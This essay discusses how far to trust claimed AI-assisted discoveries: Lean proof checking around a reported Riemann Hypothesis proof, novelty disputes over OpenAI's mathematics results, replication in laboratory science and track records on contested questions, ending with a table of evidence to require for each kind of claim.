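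Checking a proof with more kernels can't fix a formal statement that differs from the intended one. Suppose there is a 1% chance of such a difference and a 0.1% chance that the kernel has a relevant bug. Adding a second, equally reliable kernel with independent bugs reduces the chance that both fail to one in a million, but the total chance of error only falls from about 1.1% to 1%. Having another expert read the statement would help more. This is fairly easy for the Riemann Hypothesis, because the statement is short and Lean's library already defines most of what it needs. A new theory with a hundred new definitions would take much longer to check.

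By late November there was therefore very strong evidence that the theorem is true, but much weaker evidence that anyone understood the proof. Rubinstein's guide runs to 265 pages and still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it states without proving outright. The Clay Institute awards its prize only after publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The machine-assisted proof was easier to verify than a rival proof written without AI, though probably harder to learn from. Mathematicians were still working through that rival, a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

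### Credit and understanding

Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but it cannot detect plagiarism. The ten results that OpenAI published in August all had Lean certificates, and OpenAI accepts responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The disputes were about novelty. Howlett, in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, reports that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University recognised a key sphere-packing argument from a paper he and a collaborator published in 2016. Another result, in group theory, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI's announcement originally said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, but the company later changed the wording. The Navier–Stokes result led to a more serious dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the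 problem with Alpöge, believes that OpenAI knew about their approach, while OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs.

Formal proofs also don't show how a system found a result, which matters to a buyer who wants to know what the model can do alone, even if every theorem is true. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper in its October release came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland advised people to treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. The advisory group had asked companies to disclose their models, prompts and computing time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, but OpenAI did not publish the prompts.

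Some critics doubt that a machine check produces knowledge. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) return to an argument they made with Alan Perlis in 1979, that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. They call the October release industrial pollution because it uses up the limited attention this process needs. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, takes a milder position in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes results that Lean has verified but considers this basically an appeal to authority, since he does not know they are true until he has studied them himself.

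Friedman is right that someone who only hears that a proof compiled is trusting whoever ran the check, but people who cite a theorem from a journal without reading its proof are also trusting whoever checked it. In a formal check, the kernel cannot skip a step as a tired referee might, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the check. For the narrow purpose of relying on a theorem, a good formal check seems to be better evidence than ordinary refereeing. DeMillo and Lipton have a stronger case about what mathematics is for. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that the Navier–Stokes problem had never been only about the answer, and that extracting any human understanding from the AI's proof had been very difficult.

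### Claims without a quick check

Fields outside mathematics rarely have anything like a proof-checking kernel. Suppose a company announces that its AI model has discovered a new family of enzymes. A university laboratory replies that it was already studying these enzymes and that one of its members had told the model about its unpublished results.

The enzymes could work as the company says and the laboratory's complaint could still be justified. Other laboratories have to repeat the experiments to find out whether the enzymes work. Somebody also has to ask people in the field, including those who have not published yet, whether the discovery was new. A literature search would miss unpublished findings, and a model could repeat them to someone who believes they are new. Investigators need to know what information the model had received, in conversation or in training, to determine what it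 contributed, and the company would probably hold much of that record.

Laboratory evidence also builds up slowly. Suppose a claim about an enzyme has a prior probability of 1 in 100, and an experiment gives a positive result 80% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. One positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16 and raises the probability to about 14%. A positive result from a second laboratory raises it to 72%, and one from a third raises it to 98%. This calculation holds only if the laboratories do not share a source of error, such as the same contaminated sample.

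When experts disagree, deciding whether to rely on an AI system's answer is harder than choosing between two experts. For example, economists disagree about how many jobs a given rise in the minimum wage would eliminate. A chatbot that takes a side was trained largely on economists' own writing, so its opinion is hardly independent evidence. Testers also can't count its false positives on questions that nobody has settled. They could test it on old controversies that evidence has since resolved, but its training data probably includes the outcomes.

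The best available test is to record the system's predictions before the results are known. Suppose it predicts the outcomes of 80 disputed policy changes and gets 60 right, with the same accuracy whichever way they turn out. Its answer to a similar question then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. If it predicts job losses, an economist who had put their probability at 20% should raise it to about 43%, which is a useful update but not a reason to abandon her own view.

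Some questions have no agreed test even in principle, such as how much a fish's suffering matters compared with a dog's. An AI system cannot have a track record on these questions, because nobody can say which of its past answers were correct. It can still offer an argument that readers had not considered, and they can check the argument for factual errors and contradictions. But they have no grounds for accepting the conclusion merely because the system reached it.

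### What to require

| Kind of claim | What to require before relying on it |
|---|---|
| A theorem with a formal proof | Experts confirm that the formal statement is the intended one; outsiders list its assumptions and rerun the check, preferably with a second kernel |
| A theorem with only a written proof | Specialists whom the developer does not control read the whole argument |
| A proof that the developer keeps private | Publication, or a record on equally hard problems that would justify belief without it |
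| A discovery about nature | Independent laboratories repeat it, using their own materials |
| The claim that a result is new, or that AI found it alone | A search by specialists, the prompts and logs, the number of failed attempts, and access to the model |
| An answer that divides the experts | A record of predictions on similar questions, made before the outcomes were known |
| An answer that no agreed test could settle | No deference; judge the arguments |

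These requirements apply to believing a claim or acting on it. A researcher can explore an unproven result without relying on it by stating her own conclusion conditionally. For generations, mathematicians proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true, then...", which would have been correct even if the hypothesis had turned out to be false. Someone who builds on one of OpenAI's unformalised manuscripts can do the same by naming the manuscript's result as an assumption.
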